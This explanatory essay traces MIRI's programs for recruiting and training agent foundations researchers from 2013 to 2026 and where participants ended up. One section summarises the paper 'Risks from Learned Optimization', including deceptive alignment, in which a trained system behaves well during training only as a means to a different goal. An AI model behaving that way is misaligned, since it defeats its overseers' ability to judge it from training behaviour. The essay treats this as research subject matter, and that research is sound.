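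The list in CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019*, a year later, no longer names any branch of mathematics. It replaces forecasting with an understanding of the main disagreements among leaders in the field, so that participants could follow the reasoning behind rival proposals and judge them. Under research, it includes finding a good question, working well with others and sharing ideas through talks and papers.

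CFAR also thought that people who wanted to do mathematics should understand what drives human reasoning, so that they could allow for their biases and be less likely to deceive themselves or overlook something that confused them. It used MIRI's word "deconfusion" for the skill of noticing where the parts of an argument don't connect. There is a reasonable case for teaching this in agent foundations, because a newcomer might have to decide whether a notion such as a "logical counterfactual" means anything before trying to prove a theorem about it, while a student in an older branch of mathematics can usually rely on a supervisor to say which questions make sense. However, CFAR's page gives no evidence that the classes made anyone better at research.

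Two people who attended in 2018 have described the program. Both talk about the research and the other people there, and neither mentions the rationality classes. Daniel Filan came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI (2018) reported that he discussed alignment problems with MIRI's researchers and with people early in their careers, and listed this among his work in educating new researchers, so he was evidently there partly to teach. Evan Hubinger, then an undergraduate at Harvey Mudd College, remembered the program as somewhere "a bunch of people can come together" and try to do research.

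### Sixteen days in 2016

According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*, the program opened with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a day of rest. MIRI then taught a two-day course on its research agenda. Participants spent the next three days working together on research topics, much as they would at a MIRI research workshop, and then had another day off.

On the last three days, which were a mixture, participants practised forecasting in the style of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies how accurate predictions are. In this kind of exercise, people give probabilities for events that will soon either happen or not, and then score their answers. A common score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores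 are better.

Participants also discussed "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail under attack instead of checking that it works in ordinary use. They met individually with MIRI's researchers and planned future research and collaborations.

These phases and the two free days add up to 14 days, so arrival and departure may account for the other two. Only five days went to MIRI's agenda and joint research, while the CFAR retreat took four. The research part was no longer than one of the short 2015 workshops. But MIRI's staff had much more time with the participants, and could see how they approached an unfamiliar subject, argued about a forecast and behaved after a week together. MIRI wrote that the programs had been useful for identifying future staff, but that their main purpose was to develop problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions.

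### Fixed points

In 2018 Scott Garrabrant wrote a set of *Fixed Point Exercises* to introduce people to the core ideas and tools of agent foundations. MIRI listed them among the publications it expected to be most useful that year. A fixed point of a function is a value that the function leaves unchanged. Fixed points matter in this field because the agents it studies reason about themselves. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to show that a system can assign suitable probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and logical induction uses one to set its prices.

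A textbook exercise shows how such a proof works. The task is to prove that if a continuous function *f* maps the numbers from 0 to 1 into the same range, then *f*(*x*) = *x* for some *x*.

1. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into equal pieces. Colour each endpoint *x* blue if *f*(*x*) ≥ *x*, and green if *f*(*x*) < *x*.
2. The point 0 is blue, since *f*(0) cannot be less than 0. If the point 1 is also blue, then *f*(1) = 1, which solves the problem. Otherwise 1 is green.
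3. Going from blue at 0 to green at 1, the colour must change from blue to green somewhere. At least one piece therefore has a blue left end and a green right end.
4. Repeat this with smaller and smaller pieces. Each round gives a two-coloured piece, and infinitely many of these pieces must crowd around some point *c*.
5. There are then blue points and green points as close to *c* as we like. Since *f* is continuous, the blue points imply that *f*(*c*) ≥ *c*, and the green points that *f*(*c*) ≤ *c*. So *f*(*c*) = *c*.

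To see why an agent might need this, suppose a website publishes the probability *p* that a restaurant will be full on Friday, and people stay away when the figure is high. If the true probability is 0.9 − 0.6*p*, the only accurate forecast is 56.25%, because 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625. If the restaurant instead fills up only when the published figure is below 50%, the true probability jumps from 1 to 0 at that point, step 5 fails, and every forecast the website could publish is wrong. Jessica Taylor removed the same kind of jump from logical induction by suggesting that traders respond continuously to prices.

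### A day for writing

On 10 July 2018, four days before the program ended, the organisers gave everyone the whole day to write up their ideas for the AI Alignment Forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists 28 posts under 24 names. Linda Linsefors wrote three, on subjects including betting and the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what someone should believe if she may have woken up before and forgotten it. Filan wrote about making machine learning systems transparent. One participant posted some objections to utility functions, the numerical scores economists use to represent preferences, and then tried again to explain them in a second post.

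Some of the authors were already experts. Garrabrant's post got the highest score from readers' votes, 87 points, followed by Abram Demski's with 58. Half of the posts have 15 points or fewer, but votes partly reflect an author's reputation, and a first post written in a day will often be rough. The writing day gave newcomers a reason to finish something that MIRI's staff could read, as the short reports of December 2013 had done for Nate Soares.

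MIRI thought the 2018 program was more mathematical than the previous one, that participants got further into alignment problems than in earlier years, and that the program did more to start lasting collaborations. At least one large collaboration did follow.

The organisers repeated the exercise on 22 August 2019, two days before that year's program ended. Pace (2019), in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*, lists 32 posts besides an opening announcement. This time the two posts with the most points were by a participant, Daniel Kokotajlo. "The Commitment Races problem", with 165 points, is about agents that gain by committing before others do, and so may commit before thinking enough. The other argues that one AI project could gain a decisive lead over the rest of the world even if AI improves gradually. John Wentworth wrote four posts, including one on markets and logical induction.

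MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* calls the program "very successful" and highlights work by Kokotajlo, Wentworth, Hubinger and Adele Lopez. The organisers had aimed the program at people interested in the problems of "Embedded Agency", Demski and Garrabrant's account of agents that are part of the world they reason about, but the subjects of this work were varied. Kokotajlo's post on gradual progress, for instance, is about forecasting and strategy rather than the theory of agents. By then, MIRI and CFAR were running separate, shorter AIRCS workshops for programmers.

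### The hires from 2015

In its 2016 recap, MIRI credited the first program with identifying one full-time and two part-time researchers. It did not name them there, but the full-time researcher was almost certainly Garrabrant, because Mihály Bárász, the other person MIRI made an offer to after that summer's events, had not yet started work. The 2016 program had 14 participants and MIRI called it smaller than the first, so the first must have had at least 15. These three hires were therefore at most a fifth of its participants.

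The funder Open Philanthropy formed a similar view of the program. In a passage that Timelines Wiki quotes, it said that CFAR had made only limited improvements over two years, with the possible exception of this program. It understood the program to have been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". The wording suggests that Open Philanthropy relied on what others had told it. MIRI already knew Garrabrant before the program, though the program may have helped MIRI decide to hire him.

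The 2015 program introduced MIRI to Nick Tarleton, who had studied computer science and decision science at Carnegie Mellon University. He worked with MIRI there on the consequences of goals proposed for AI systems. More than two years later, in December 2017, MIRI announced that he was joining as an engineer. He had also been the lead architect at Quixey, a search startup. MIRI was then starting new lines of research and wanted programmers who could carry out experiments, so his job was not the kind of mathematical research that the 2014 agenda had called for.

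### The interns of 2018

In 2018 MIRI also ran a ten-week research internship, from June to August. The six interns spent part of it at the summer program and met CHAI's interns at a joint workshop. They spent the rest of the time on independent lines of research, many of them about tiling agents.

The interns looked for a form of Vingean reflection, or reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, in agents that maximise expected utility. They also summarised early research on subsystem alignment, the problem of preventing parts of an AI system from working towards goals of their own. Others built on Demski's approach to decision theory through complete class theorems. Roughly, these theorems show that a decision rule behaves as if it assigned probabilities and maximised expected utility, provided no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some.

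MIRI listed six posts from that year by Alex Appel, an intern and contractor, and two by another intern, Alex Mennen. A third intern, Alex Zhu, helped MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen run an AI safety retreat for MIT students and alumni.

Three more interns came later in the year. MIRI had received more donations than it expected and spent about $170,000 of the extra money on internships, or roughly $19,000 for each of the nine interns, who stayed two and a half months on average. MIRI said the higher pay helped it attract people with engineering skills, who had other opportunities. When it published its review of the year, it was interested in hiring three of the nine and had made formal offers to two.

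### How "Risks from Learned Optimization" began

The best-documented research to come out of the summer programs is about machine learning. Evan Hubinger describes how it began in *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, a 2020 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute. He had programmed since middle school and had written Coconut, a language that adds features to Python. He read the Sequences around the time he started college, and later ran a student club for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. At one of the movement's conferences he met people from MIRI, who invited him to do a programming internship.

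Hubinger's internship was about functional programming and type theory. While an intern, he attended the summer program, where he heard people discuss "optimization daemons". The worry was that training an AI system for one objective might produce a system that pursues another. He and some other participants decided to study the problem together.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* in June 2019, eleven months after the program. The paper starts from the fact that training a neural network is a search, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score on some objective. They call this algorithm the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. The search may sometimes find a network that itself searches, for example by comparing possible plans and choosing the one with the highest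 score. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word proposed as the opposite of "meta", and its objective the mesa-objective.

The programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training favours any mesa-objective that leads to good results on the training tasks. Suppose programmers train an agent in mazes where every door is red, and reward it for reaching a door. An agent whose mesa-objective is to reach doors and one whose mesa-objective is to reach red things will do equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the first agent still goes to a door, while the second goes just as skilfully to a red object.

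Hubinger and colleagues use *inner alignment* for the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and *outer alignment* for the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intended. An AI system with a mesa-objective needs both. The researchers are particularly concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system understands the base objective but pursues it during training only as a means to some other end. Good behaviour in training would then be poor evidence of how the system will behave later.

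"Risks from Learned Optimization" compares training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced brains with other goals, so people may decide not to have children. The paper calls this only an "evocative analogy". It leaves open whether a system must search to have a coherent goal, and whether searching is enough to give it one. It drops the term "optimization daemon" because the term came out of discussions of humans and evolution and made the systems sound too human.

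Four of the five authors have clear links to the summer of 2018:

- Evan Hubinger was a MIRI intern and wrote a post on type theory on the writing day.
- Vladimir Mikulik wrote a post that day on the Solomonoff prior, which gives simpler explanations of the data more weight.
- Joar Skalse wrote one arguing that two agents can have the same source code and different goals.
- Scott Garrabrant worked for MIRI and also wrote a post.

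Pace's list has no post under Chris van Merwijk's name, and MIRI described him, Mikulik and Skalse as external collaborators. Hubinger said he wrote the paper with others from the program, which suggests that van Merwijk attended too, though Hubinger did not name him. The paper lists its first four authors alphabetically, states that they contributed equally, and puts Garrabrant after them. It also acknowledges MIRI's support for the research and thanks Linsefors, who had written three posts on the writing day.

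Other participants were thinking about the same subject. An anonymous post from the writing day, *Conditions under which misaligned subagents can (not) arise in classifiers* (2018), argues that a program that only sorts things into categories is very unlikely to develop a part with its own goals unless it has to model complicated interactions over time. MIRI's staff had evidently been discussing the problem before Hubinger came across it. The fellows program brought together people with enough time and interest to spend most of a year answering it.

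Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 on each part of its agent foundations work. He later judged that its published work had fallen short of his predictions on decision theory, on how agents model a world that contains them, and on trusting successors. He had correctly predicted only "weak-to-modest" progress on subsystem alignment, where MIRI gave much of the credit to the paper, then forthcoming, and in a mixed category that included the *Fixed Point Exercises*. MIRI warned against reading these scores as a measure of its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected.

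Hubinger became a full-time researcher at MIRI after finishing his degree and working with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, an opportunity he says came from the paper. But in the interview he described his view as "pretty distinct" from many of his colleagues' views. Many of them thought scaling up existing machine learning was very unlikely to produce an aligned system, and looked for a different way to build AI. Hubinger agreed that inner alignment was the main obstacle, but was more hopeful that researchers could overcome it with methods like those already in use.

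## Why did MIRI stop running these programs, and how do people enter the field now?

MIRI's programs ended one at a time. The last research workshop in its archive took place in July 2018, after MIRI had turned to private research, for which it needed programmers more than logicians. The summer fellows program and AIRCS, a newer series of workshops for programmers, did not return after the pandemic began in 2020. MIRI's leaders lost hope in the private research that same year. By 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research, and that year it closed MIRIx and parted with its agent foundations team.

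### The machine learning agenda

MIRI's research began to change in 2016, its busiest year for workshops. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, half of its research team, would spend most of their time on machine learning problems for at least the next year. They wanted to know how to make AI safe if methods like those of 2016 led to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. All three had attended the April 2013 workshop.

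The agenda had eight problems, most of them much closer to existing systems than the Löbian obstacle. In one, a program learns to recognise tanks from photographs in which every tank appears under a cloudy sky and every picture without a tank is sunny. If it then sees a tank in sunshine, it should notice that its training does not settle the answer, and ask. In another, a system that has studied 100 burritos should make more of them without producing odd ones, such as tiny burritos that are cheaper to make. MIRI expected these problems to suit collaboration with AI researchers better than its work on logical uncertainty did.

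That October, MIRI (2016) took questions on an online forum for effective altruists. Soares said the second agenda followed naturally from hiring researchers with their own perspectives, and that he didn't consider it a shift in strategy. Taylor, who led the new work, still described the ideal MIRI researcher as someone who can think about difficult philosophical problems and turn parts of them into mathematics. MIRI hoped to grow to 13 to 17 researchers, so it still had reason to look for the kind of people who had come to its early workshops.

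The machine learning agenda did not last long. According to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018), the agenda's problems had turned out less obviously tractable than MIRI's other work, and the researchers working on them had moved on to other projects.

### Research behind closed doors

A larger change came in spring 2017, when MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff now thought AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected. MIRI's researchers disagreed about dates, but on average they gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. One reason was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. If AGI was closer, fewer important new groups would have time to enter the field, so MIRI's relationships with existing groups mattered more.

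MIRI also started exploratory research that it planned to keep private at least until late 2017, and looked for software engineers to test its ideas. It reduced its events budget because it was holding more internal retreats and fewer events like the 2015 workshop series and the 2016 colloquium. This is the most direct explanation MIRI gave for holding fewer workshops. A lack of money was not the reason. In 2017, MIRI raised about $5.8 million, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, and spent about $2.1 million. Its spending grew to around $6 million in 2019.

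Soares (2018) outlined the private research in *2018 Update*. MIRI was writing software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, to test its intuitions. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. MIRI wanted the alternative to be as widely applicable and to produce systems people could understand and direct. Soares saw this as the same kind of problem that agent foundations addressed, approached from a different angle.

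The new work made a large difference to recruitment. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". Agent foundations gave researchers few signs of whether they were on the right track, so MIRI had insisted that new staff share its taste in problems very closely. In the new work, the next step was clearer and programmers could at least see whether their code ran, so MIRI could hire good engineers without a PhD, a machine learning background or research experience. It no longer needed to watch someone work on open problems for a week to find out whether they would be useful.

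In the same post, Soares explained MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" policy. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

Soares's main worry was that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He gave two examples from mathematics to show why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and an alignment result like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering methods that can. Soares did not think MIRI could tell in advance which example a new insight would resemble.

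He also argued that secrecy helped people think. Researchers had told MIRI that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Writing for outsiders also took time, and hardly any machine learning researchers used MIRI's published results.

The first cost of the policy that Soares listed was that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. If it shared less of its work, it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations and see which went well. The research workshops had provided those chances. In 2013 a visitor could hear about an open problem on Monday and be working on it with Yudkowsky by Wednesday, which would have been impossible if the problem were secret. MIRI still published some of its agent foundations research,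 so the policy did not rule out workshops on that subject, but its leaders were now most excited about other research.

Soares promised to work hard to make up for the loss in recruitment. He also wrote that MIRI was not trying to build the field, because he thought most of the research activity inspired by concern about AGI was already outreach and field-building.

### AIRCS

MIRI tried to solve its recruitment problem mainly through AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops it ran with CFAR. The first was in February 2018, and there were seven more that year. The workshops lasted four and a half days according to Soares, or four according to the program's web page, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*. The page describes workshops at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay. MIRI paid all expenses, including travel from anywhere in the world.

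The organisers recruited many participants from groups whose style of thinking they liked, such as functional programmers, who build software largely out of mathematical functions. Applicants first talked with the staff. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who helped with recruitment, admitted only people he thought were probably good enough for a technical job at MIRI, whether or not they wanted one.

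Participants spent their days in talks, classes, discussions and walks, and their evenings playing games or on a night hike. They learned some of CFAR's reasoning techniques and discussed forecasting, different researchers' views of the technical problems, and possible directions for research. Unlike participants in the early research workshops, they did not spend their days trying to prove theorems. This suited the programmers, who were a mixed group, and the hosts, who could not discuss most of their current work.

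MIRI (2018) told donors at the end of the year that the workshops had led to one full-time research hire, and that about ten other people, including two recent interns, had good prospects of joining in 2019. In its review of 2018, MIRI also counted four internships and mentioned several participants who had since joined other safety organisations. If the 2018 workshops had about 15 participants each, as later ones did, MIRI made one hire from about 120 places, though hiring was only one of its aims.

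MIRI's forecast about the ten good prospects seems to have been too optimistic. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that its research team had grown by eight people in two years. Three had arrived in 2018, which leaves about five for 2019. One of the five was Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI already knew from his internship and the summer program. Unless departures offset other hires, fewer than half of the prospects joined in the year MIRI had expected. Even so, MIRI said its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS. It had held eight more workshops in 2019 and expected to run ten in 2020.

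MIRI also paid a few people to retrain. Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 to let skilled people study for three to six months before looking for work in AI alignment. In 2018, MIRI made two grants totaling $54,000, and one recipient later became a research scientist at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit.

MIRI was still hiring for agent foundations in 2018, but "at a much slower pace". It advised candidates to discuss alignment problems on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum or at a MIRIx group. It said it generally hired people it had got to know in those places, on visits or at the summer program. Soares recommended the summer program to "mathy folks" interested in agent foundations, and AIRCS to computer scientists interested in the new research. By the end of 2019, MIRI was considering a shorter summer program for 2020.

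### The plans for 2020

According to the AIRCS page, the most recent workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic, so MIRI cannot have held all ten it had planned. The last summer program was in 2019. The workshops and the summer program both depended on people flying in from many places to share bedrooms and meals, and in March 2020 MIRI moved most of its staff out of Berkeley to more rural areas.

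The pandemic explains why the programs stopped but not why they never resumed. In December, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in Soares's words. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the research to keep it as their main focus. They thought it was moving too slowly for the time they had left. Soares did not know whether it had failed because of how they carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. Outsiders could not judge either, since MIRI had published hardly any of the research.

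Some of the staff left, others tried to rescue the project, and the leadership looked for a new plan. MIRI therefore no longer needed a steady supply of engineers, which had been the main reason for expanding AIRCS. Its December statement did not mention AIRCS or the summer program. In 2023 it added a note to the AIRCS page saying it was not actively planning more workshops, again without giving a reason. The most likely reason is the loss of the research program, because people had been travelling to events again for some time by then.

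This explanation fits the summer program less well, because agent foundations had not failed in the same way. The public work from 2020 that MIRI found most interesting was in that field. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and 2018 intern Alex Appel had worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. A summer program could have prepared people for either project. But MIRI's leaders were searching for a new strategy, which made it hard for MIRI to tell newcomers what to work on.

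MIRI still believed in the format. It observed that small research retreats seemed to produce an unusual number of good conversations, and some of its researchers had found the same while living together in quarantine. It hoped to create a workplace where such conversations happened every day, possibly outside the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2013 it had used these gatherings to meet new people, but now it wanted the benefits for its existing staff.

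### The turn to policy

MIRI changed its strategy again in 2023. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024), who had just become chief executive, wrote that MIRI now had three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, public communication in support of that agreement, and research. The first two would probably take priority over research. Bourgon thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

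Bourgon gave two reasons: OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some people at MIRI had expected, and the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about AI better than MIRI had predicted. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most-read page on the magazine's website for a week. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

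MIRI's forecasts help explain why training new mathematicians had lost its appeal. In autumn 2023, most of its researchers answered a poll about when AGI would arrive, and their median answer was nine years. Taylor and Critch had each taken more than two years to go from their first workshop to a full-time job at MIRI, and logical induction came three years after that workshop. If AGI was nine years away, a newcomer would have little time to learn the subject and then contribute something AI developers could use.

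One MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's post. They agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought that research was its greater advantage in the longer run. They suggested using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards, and doubted that much regulation would succeed in the following one to three years.

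MIRI kept recruiting, but it now needed different people. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) announced openings for researchers and technical writers on a new team that would study the technical side of AI regulation. The team had two members and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. MIRI was also hiring writers and other communications staff. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

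### Why MIRI let the agent foundations team go

At the end of June 2024, the agent foundations team left MIRI to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had "sponsored" the team, but that as AI advanced they had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. The leadership considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own money while MIRI handled its finances (fiscal sponsorship), but decided against both. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and called it a true attempt at one of humanity's most important problems.

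Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The discussions that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

A reader of the newsletter thought MIRI was contradicting itself. If MIRI wanted governments to pause AI development, the reader argued, someone would have to use the extra time to solve the problems that made the pause necessary. The reader asked why MIRI would not at least act as the team's fiscal sponsor. Someone at MIRI replied that it still funded some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. The person replying was personally glad that agent foundations work existed.

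According to a remark in Bourgon's post, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that people should not attempt to align AI at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to find ways to enhance human intelligence first, and leave alignment to the smarter people who would result. On that view, a long pause would not make agent foundations a priority for today's mathematicians, so the lack of time that MIRI cited was only part of the explanation.

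Other readers thought the separation might be good for both sides. One said MIRI could now take more controversial political positions without affecting the researchers, who might get money from funders who disliked MIRI's politics. Another had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the theory should be ready in case AI systems became able to help with the research. After talking to the team, this reader decided the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in its work, and started helping it find a fiscal sponsor. These opinions are about the effects of the split and do not contradict MIRI's account of why it happened.

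Not everyone at MIRI came to see the team as a mistake. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser the following year (MIRI, 2025), an employee giving a personal opinion called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency.

### Entering the field without MIRI

MIRI's programs had led towards jobs at MIRI, which no longer had any in agent foundations after June 2024. Even established researchers had difficulty at first. More than a month after leaving MIRI, Demski had no job and no secured funding, and he had set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly. Newcomers would have found it even harder to get paid for this work.

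The field has since regained a team that plans to train people. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names five members: himself, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen, who had also worked at MIRI, writes that they will continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team" and try to create new theory for understanding minds. He compares AI with other fields of engineering, in most of which engineers can reason precisely about situations nobody has seen yet and use that reasoning in their designs. The team will recruit more experienced researchers first, then interns and junior researchers.

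MIRI also prioritized veterans over newcomers in 2014. Resolution's future interns will have much more to read than newcomers did then. Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Exercises*, Soares's research guide and the field guide for MIRIx groups were all written for people learning without a teacher, and Levine has suggested open problems to mathematicians who are new to AI safety. LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two of the places where MIRI told candidates in 2018 to make themselves known, have outlasted MIRI's own programs. Someone who wants to enter the field can still study alone and write about it where researchers will see it, as Soares did in 2013.

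An internship is a more expensive way to try people out than a workshop. Each MIRI intern in 2018 cost nearly four times what MIRI had expected to spend on a week-long workshop in 2013. Interns have months to show what they can do, but a small team can take only a few and must choose them before seeing them work.

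## Which recruits stayed in agent foundations, and where did the others go?

At least four of the 69 outside participants in MIRI's 2013 and 2015 workshops were still doing agent foundations research in 2025 or 2026: Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy. None of them works at MIRI now. Other participants moved to different kinds of AI safety work. For example, Jan Leike led a safety team at OpenAI until 2024, and Paul Christiano took a government post that year.

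### The count

This count starts from fixed lists because a collection of success stories would mostly contain people who became well known. Two of them come from the rosters in MIRI's archive, one for the five workshops of 2013 and one for the six introductory workshops of 2015. Excluding people already on MIRI's staff, they contain 34 and 40 visitors. Demski, Leike, Jacob Hilton, Jonathan Lee and Michele Reilly are on both, so the two lists cover 69 people.

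Another list contains the eleven people who, as far as MIRI's records show, joined its full-time staff after attending a workshop, a MIRIx group or a summer program. Eight of them are also among the 69: Andrew Critch, Demski, Eisenstat, Benya Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Patrick LaVictoire, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. The other three are Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who attended two workshops in 2016 before joining, and Evan Hubinger and Nick Tarleton, who attended summer programs.

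The table shows what these people were doing as of 5 December 2026.

| List | People | Agent foundations | Other AI safety work | Outside AI safety | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors, 2013 workshops | 34 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| Visitors, 2015 introductory workshops | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Both workshop lists combined | 69 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 64 |
| Full-time hires | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

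A person counts as checked only if a paper, an employer's page, their own account or a similar source shows what they were doing in 2025 or 2026. Everyone else is counted in the last column, including several people who are well known in AI safety, and being counted there does not mean that someone left the field. The zeros don't show whether anyone left either, because people who left AI safety are harder to trace than people who still publish in it, and are probably most common among those not checked. The table therefore shows that at least 4 of 69 people (about 6%) stayed, but not how many left.

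Soares is the only person in the category of other AI safety work. By June 2024 he had turned from agent foundations to other priorities. An employee discussing MIRI's 2025 fundraiser said they could not speak for Soares, Yudkowsky or Malo Bourgon, which suggests that Soares was still one of MIRI's leaders.

All four people who stayed attended an introductory workshop in 2015, and only Demski had also come in 2013. MIRI's early hiring suggests a different pattern, since it hired four researchers from the long workshop of April 2013, which none of the four who stayed attended. By 2015 MIRI had published its agenda, and people could arrive already working on one of its problems, as Garrabrant and Eisenstat did. However, the four researchers hired from the April 2013 workshop are all in the last column, so checking where they went could close much of the gap between the 2013 and 2015 workshops.

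### Who came back

Later workshop rosters provide a second measure of who stayed, and they cover all 34 visitors from 2013. Nineteen of those visitors came to another MIRI workshop in a later year. Those who were at a university or research institute when they first came returned at a similar rate to the others (14 of 26, compared with 5 of 8).

Fewer lasted beyond 2015. Thirteen of the 34 are on a roster from 2016 to 2018, as are nine of the 35 people who first came in 2015. Of those nine, five returned only for workshops on machine learning, and two only for the one on type theory and theorem provers. The other two, Garrabrant and Eisenstat, returned for workshops on the agent foundations agenda itself. MIRI held more workshops on machine learning than on agent foundations in those years, which partly explains this pattern.

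The other 47 of the 69 are on no roster after 2015. That is poor evidence that they lost interest, though many of them may have. The 47 include Kosoy and Stuart Armstrong, who was still a research associate in 2018, according to MIRI's review of that year. A few of the 47 may also have returned for the 2016 colloquium workshops, whose rosters list institutions but not names.

### Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant

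Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant belonged to the team that MIRI let go in 2024, and all three are now on the agent foundations team at Resolution. Of the four who stayed in the field, Demski has written most about why he continued. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he says that several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. He also thought that confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, was still holding AI safety back.

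He did want to work more openly. Years of secret research at MIRI had left him with "a somewhat burned-out feeling". He found it hard to see how such work could affect the future, since nobody had explained to him what would happen if MIRI came up with something good enough. He also thought research went much more slowly without outside feedback, though some people at MIRI thought the opposite. He planned to publish more and open some of his research calls to the public.

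At first he had no reliable funding for this. One reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level on his donation page to earn a salary. Others told him to add higher levels because some people choose the top one, and someone promptly signed up at $500.

By January 2026 Demski's funding was more secure. He reported in *Understanding Trust project update* that grants and donations had paid for his research in 2025 and would cover 2026, and he was starting to raise money for 2027. He had also begun to train other people, running a project with four mentees in spring 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a program for people new to the field. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-authored his paper "Understanding Trust". The project's weekly meetings continued after it ended, and he was going to mentor again in summer 2026 at MATS, another training program.

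Demski still works mainly on tiling, or trust between an agent and its successors. On a fundraising page for the project, Demski gives four reasons to study it. It could show when AI systems will keep their own safety properties, when people can justifiably trust an AI, and whether an AI will choose to interfere with human decisions. It could also help researchers rule out theories of rational decision that an agent would want to abandon.

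His next paper, "Communication & Trust" (2025), drops the unrealistic assumption in "Understanding Trust" that self-modification is a separate set of actions with known effects that always work. A robot can also damage its own computer by falling down the stairs, so in the newer paper the agent believes that any action has some chance of disrupting its computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

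Eisenstat has developed a new theory called condensation. *Research directions in condensation* describes it as a mathematical theory of how to organise descriptions of the world into conceptual parts. Roughly, it treats knowledge as a library where a reader looks up answers to questions, and asks how to divide the material into books so that the reader has as little to read as possible. If the questions are about the weather in twenty towns and each town has its own book, every book has to describe the same storm. It is better to have one book about the storm and a thin one for each town, and "storm" then becomes a concept. Claude Shannon's information theory limits how much reading this can save, because it sets a minimum average length for any set of answers.

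Demski writes that most of his hope for progress comes from this theory. He wants to define agency and alignment in a way that still works when an agent changes the concepts it uses to describe the world. For example, an AI that switches from describing the world as solid objects to describing it as particles should still be able to identify what its instructions refer to. Other people have also taken up the theory. *Research directions in condensation* refers to Demski's posts and to 2026 posts by Gillen, Chiang and Kirchner, and proposes further work. This progress is early and conceptual, and no one has yet applied it to real AI systems.

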